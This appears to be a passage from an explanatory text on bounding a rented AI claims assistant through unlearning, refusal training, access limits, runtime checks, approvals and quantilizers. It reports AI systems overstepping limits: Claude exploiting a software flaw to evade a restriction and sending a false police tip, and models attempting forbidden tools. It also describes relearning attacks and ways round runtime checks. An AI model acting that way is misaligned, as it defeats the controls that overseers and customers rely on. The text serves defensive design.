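Filtering requires training a new model, so developers would prefer to delete a skill from a finished one. Methods for this, known as unlearning, train the model further so that it does badly on the unwanted material but as well as before on everything else.

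Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, checked whether unlearned knowledge was gone. One of their datasets paired historical events with their years, chosen so that knowing some of the dates would not help a model guess the others. They had a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. With every method they tried, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pre-training that the retraining had not mentioned, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

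Later methods do less damage to other skills but are not much more durable. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) lowered a small model's accuracy on weapons-related biology questions from 64% to 30%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point. But 200 steps of training on related papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. With two older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to restore it. Reapplying the new method's original change to the weights brought back part of the unlearning, which would be useful to a provider that keeps training its own model.

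*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that resists relearning better on security questions. It also cites further evidence that harmless training can accidentally undo unlearning, which affects any business that adapts a model. If the insurer trains its assistant further on old claims, it may restore a skill the provider tried to remove. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests for forbidden skills as well as its performance tests.

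Another approach is to choose during training where the model will store a skill. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a small model's weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights, and the program switched them off while the model learned from other articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the model's original level in biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. The method slowed training on other subjects by about 6%. The model had only 254 million weights, so the result may not apply to the models businesses rent.

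### Training a system not to use a skill

A developer can also leave the skill in place and train the model to decline certain requests. This takes fewer resources than filtering, and the refusals can depend on the situation. For example, the assistant could help a customer understand an invoice but decline to alter its date, even though both tasks use much the same skill.

In practice, unlearning may differ little from safety training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study that concluded that both mainly hide knowledge. In that study, training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous skills a model had supposedly unlearned.

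An assistant that tends to refuse improper requests can also fail to do so without any retraining. If it receives 1,000 such requests a year and declines 99.5% of them, it still complies with five. That may be acceptable when the result is an indiscreet remark, but not when it is the release of a medical file. The assistant still needs training and instructions for bounds that a program cannot enforce, such as being honest with customers.

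### Withholding the means

The insurer cannot remove skills from a rented model or be certain how it will behave, but it can control what the assistant can access. Access limits work even if nobody knew a skill existed. They are also easier to test, because an engineer can use the assistant's login to request a €5,000 payment and see whether the payment system rejects it.

Businesses already control their staff in this way through minimum access rights, which let each person reach only what the job requires. The assistant likewise gets its own login, with access to one claim at a time that ends when the claim closes. It then cannot compare invoices across customers unless someone grants it access.

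Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single payments. The insurer receives about 400 small claims each working day. If a faulty assistant paid €1,000 on every claim, it would pay out €400,000 in a day without exceeding the per-claim limit. If normal payments average €300, they total about €120,000 a day, so a daily limit of €150,000 would leave room for busy days and reduce the possible loss. A limit per bank account would also catch repeated payments to the same person.

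Human approval is most useful before steps that staff cannot reverse. They can correct a note in a file, but they cannot unsend an email and may never recover money sent to an unknown account. Logs help staff find out what went wrong and whom to notify, but they don't prevent errors. The payment and email systems should write these logs themselves, and the assistant's login should not allow it to change them.

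For the claims assistant, the bounds might look like this:

| Area | Allowed | Needs approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the current claim and its attachments | Compare invoices across customers | Open medical files from other policies |
| Payments | Pay up to €1,000 to the account on the policy | Pay into a new account | Pay more than €1,000 or change a limit |
| Messages | Request a missing document with a standard letter | Send any other letter to a garage | Write in someone else's name |
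| Decisions | Pay, reject or hand over a claim | Reject a claim on suspicion of fraud | Reopen a closed claim |
| Records | Add a note | Correct a customer's details | Change or delete a log |

The insurer can enforce most of the last column by withholding access. That won't prevent the assistant from writing in someone else's name, because an assistant that can write any letter can write a deceptive one. This is one reason to require approval for any letter that isn't standard.

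Permissions that are harmless on their own can also allow a harmful action when combined. An assistant allowed to read claims for cancelled holidays and write to garages could send a customer's medical diagnosis to a mechanic. Limiting the assistant to a standard letter for garages, with blanks only for the registration number and the missing document, would prevent this.

Software flaws can let an assistant get around its access rights, and Claude has already used one to get past a restriction. If an assistant has computer security skills that its job doesn't require, the insurer has another reason to fix flaws in its own systems before connecting the assistant to them.

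### Written permissions and the GovernSpec proposal

The assistant also needs instructions that match these access rights, or it will waste time on actions the systems block. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) proposes a standard layout for such instructions, building on GovernSpec, Liu's earlier format for writing an AI task as a contract. The layout has separate headings for parts such as required inputs, permissions, evidence, output and handover. The "human gates" heading lists the points where the assistant must wait for a person's approval. A manager can quickly see whether any of these parts is missing.

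Liu tested the layout in three studies in May 2026. One used 15 invented office tasks and eight models, with other language models as graders. All eight models scored higher with the layout than with minimal or no instructions. But they scored almost the same with ordinary instructions that had similar content, with six doing slightly better with the layout and two slightly worse. The content therefore seems to matter more than the headings.

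In another study, Liu rewrote eight publicly available sets of instructions in the new layout. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%, and the rate at which models did more than they should fell from 2.2% to 0.3%. The study did not compare the rewritten instructions with ordinary ones of similar content, so some of the improvement may come from rules Liu added while rewriting.

The remaining study gave eight models simulated tools, some of which could do damage if real. The models tried to use the high-risk tools 42 times in total with no instructions, six times with the new layout, eight times with ordinary detailed instructions and four times with minimal ones. Claude Opus 4.7 made two attempts without instructions and four with the new layout. These numbers are too small to rank the three kinds of instruction, but they show that written permissions do not prevent every forbidden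 attempt. The simulated system blocked all the attempts, and Liu concludes that real systems need such blocks too.

The proposal is largely untested in real work, because all the tasks were invented, the graders were models and no business took part. It is still a useful checklist for an insurer that has to write instructions anyway.

### Runtime checks

A runtime check is a small program that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the program lets it go ahead only if it satisfies a stated rule. For payments on a single claim, the rule might be

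amount already paid + new payment ≤ €1,000

If the assistant has paid €400 and proposes another €700, the check blocks the second payment because the total would be €1,100. A rule that applied to each payment separately would allow both.

A check like this can guarantee that the assistant never breaks the rule, however capable it is and whatever its tendencies. The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, every payment must pass through the check. If a file contains a staff member's password, the assistant may be able to use it to make a payment without the check. Second, the check must have correct information. Suppose that after the €400 payment, two proposals for €500 arrive at once. If the check compares both with the old total, it will approve both, and the insurer will have paid €1,400. The program therefore has to record each payment before it considers the next. Third, the rule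 must match what the insurer wants. This rule does not stop a customer from splitting a large repair into two claims.

Engineers can examine a short program like this thoroughly and may even prove that it is correct, which is not practical for a language model with billions of weights. But the guarantee covers only what the program can check, such as an amount or an account number, and not whether a letter is misleading. The insurer could have a second language model judge each letter, but that model would make mistakes too.

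Another limit of runtime checks is that they can only stop actions. If every customer must receive a reply within ten days, a program can raise an alarm on the ninth day, but it cannot make the assistant write a good reply.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits harm without a list of forbidden actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and is scored without regard to whether it causes a crash.

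A quantilizer starts from the actions people ordinarily take and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction q (the best 10% if q = 0.1) and chooses among them at random, in proportion to how common they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

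The mathematical guarantee is short. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Discarding all but the best fraction q can raise the probability of any remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm the action does, and is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a)

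The sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so at q = 0.1 the quantilizer does at most ten times that harm on average.

Suppose claims handlers have 1,000 equally common ways of settling a claim. One of them causes €2,000 of harm and gets the highest score, while the others cause no harm.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
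| At random, like an ordinary handler | 0.1% | €2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | €20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | €200 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | €2,000 |

A smaller q allows better scores but weakens the limit on harm.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary behaviour it starts from, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. The insurer's records of what its handlers did include mistakes and few cases involving new products. If handlers acted improperly in one claim in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do so in one in 100, or about 1,000 claims a year. The calculation also assumes that an action does the same harm however often the system takes it. One investor who sells in a hurry does little damage, but thousands of copies of a trading system selling at once could cause a crash.

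*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Large hidden benefits might then cancel out large hidden harms among ordinary actions, and the quantilizer might select mainly the harmful actions.

Carey also tried the method in three simple games, using records of human play. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured only how far it leaned forwards. Programs that maximised this score leaned until they fell over. In all three games, quantilizers did better than score-maximising programs by the measure the designer really cared about. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball,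 the only game where the guarantee applied in theory.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that methods of this kind restrict all of a system's planning, useful or not, and concludes that they would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. A quantilizer also only takes actions from the ordinary set, so it could not have found a move that no human would play.

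The insurer could approximate a quantilizer by having the assistant draft 50 plans for obtaining a missing invoice, then choosing one of the five best at random. The chosen plan's expected harm would be at most ten times the average harm of the assistant's unselected plans. The insurer would first have to measure that average. The insurer should not set payments this way, because two customers with identical claims could receive different amounts.

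### Unforeseen cases, routine approvals and lost abilities

Nobody can foresee every case, so a list of forbidden actions can miss harmful ones, as happened with Claude's false police tip. A list of permitted actions fails more safely because it blocks whatever its writers did not think of. If the browser could only read pages, the model could not have sent the tip. But limiting the system to permitted actions does not ensure that it performs them well. The assistant is allowed to reject claims and may still reject one unfairly, so staff have to keep reviewing a sample of its decisions.

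Approvals can become a formality, as in the earlier example of the manager with 50 harmless requests. The insurer can measure this by slipping in requests it knows are improper. If the manager rejects 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, although with so few requests the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

The best remedy is usually to ask for fewer approvals. If 5% of claims need approval, a manager receives about 20 requests each working day and can review them all in less than two hours, at five minutes each. If half of all claims need approval, reviewing them at that pace would take nearly 17 hours a day, so the manager would have to approve most of them without reading them properly. Each request should also include the original documents, since the assistant's summary may make a poor case look convincing.

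Tight bounds can also block abilities that make a general model worth paying for. Suppose the insurer does not let its assistant run programs, so the assistant hands over the 3% of claims that arrive in unusual file formats. At €8 per handover and 100,000 claims a year, this costs €24,000. If permission to run programs carried even a 1% annual chance of a €5 million security breach, the expected loss would be €50,000, so the restriction would be worth keeping. A separate tool that only converts files into plain text could recover most of the €24,000 without letting the assistant run its own programs. By reviewing blocked requests each month, the insurer could find other bans that a narrow tool could replace.
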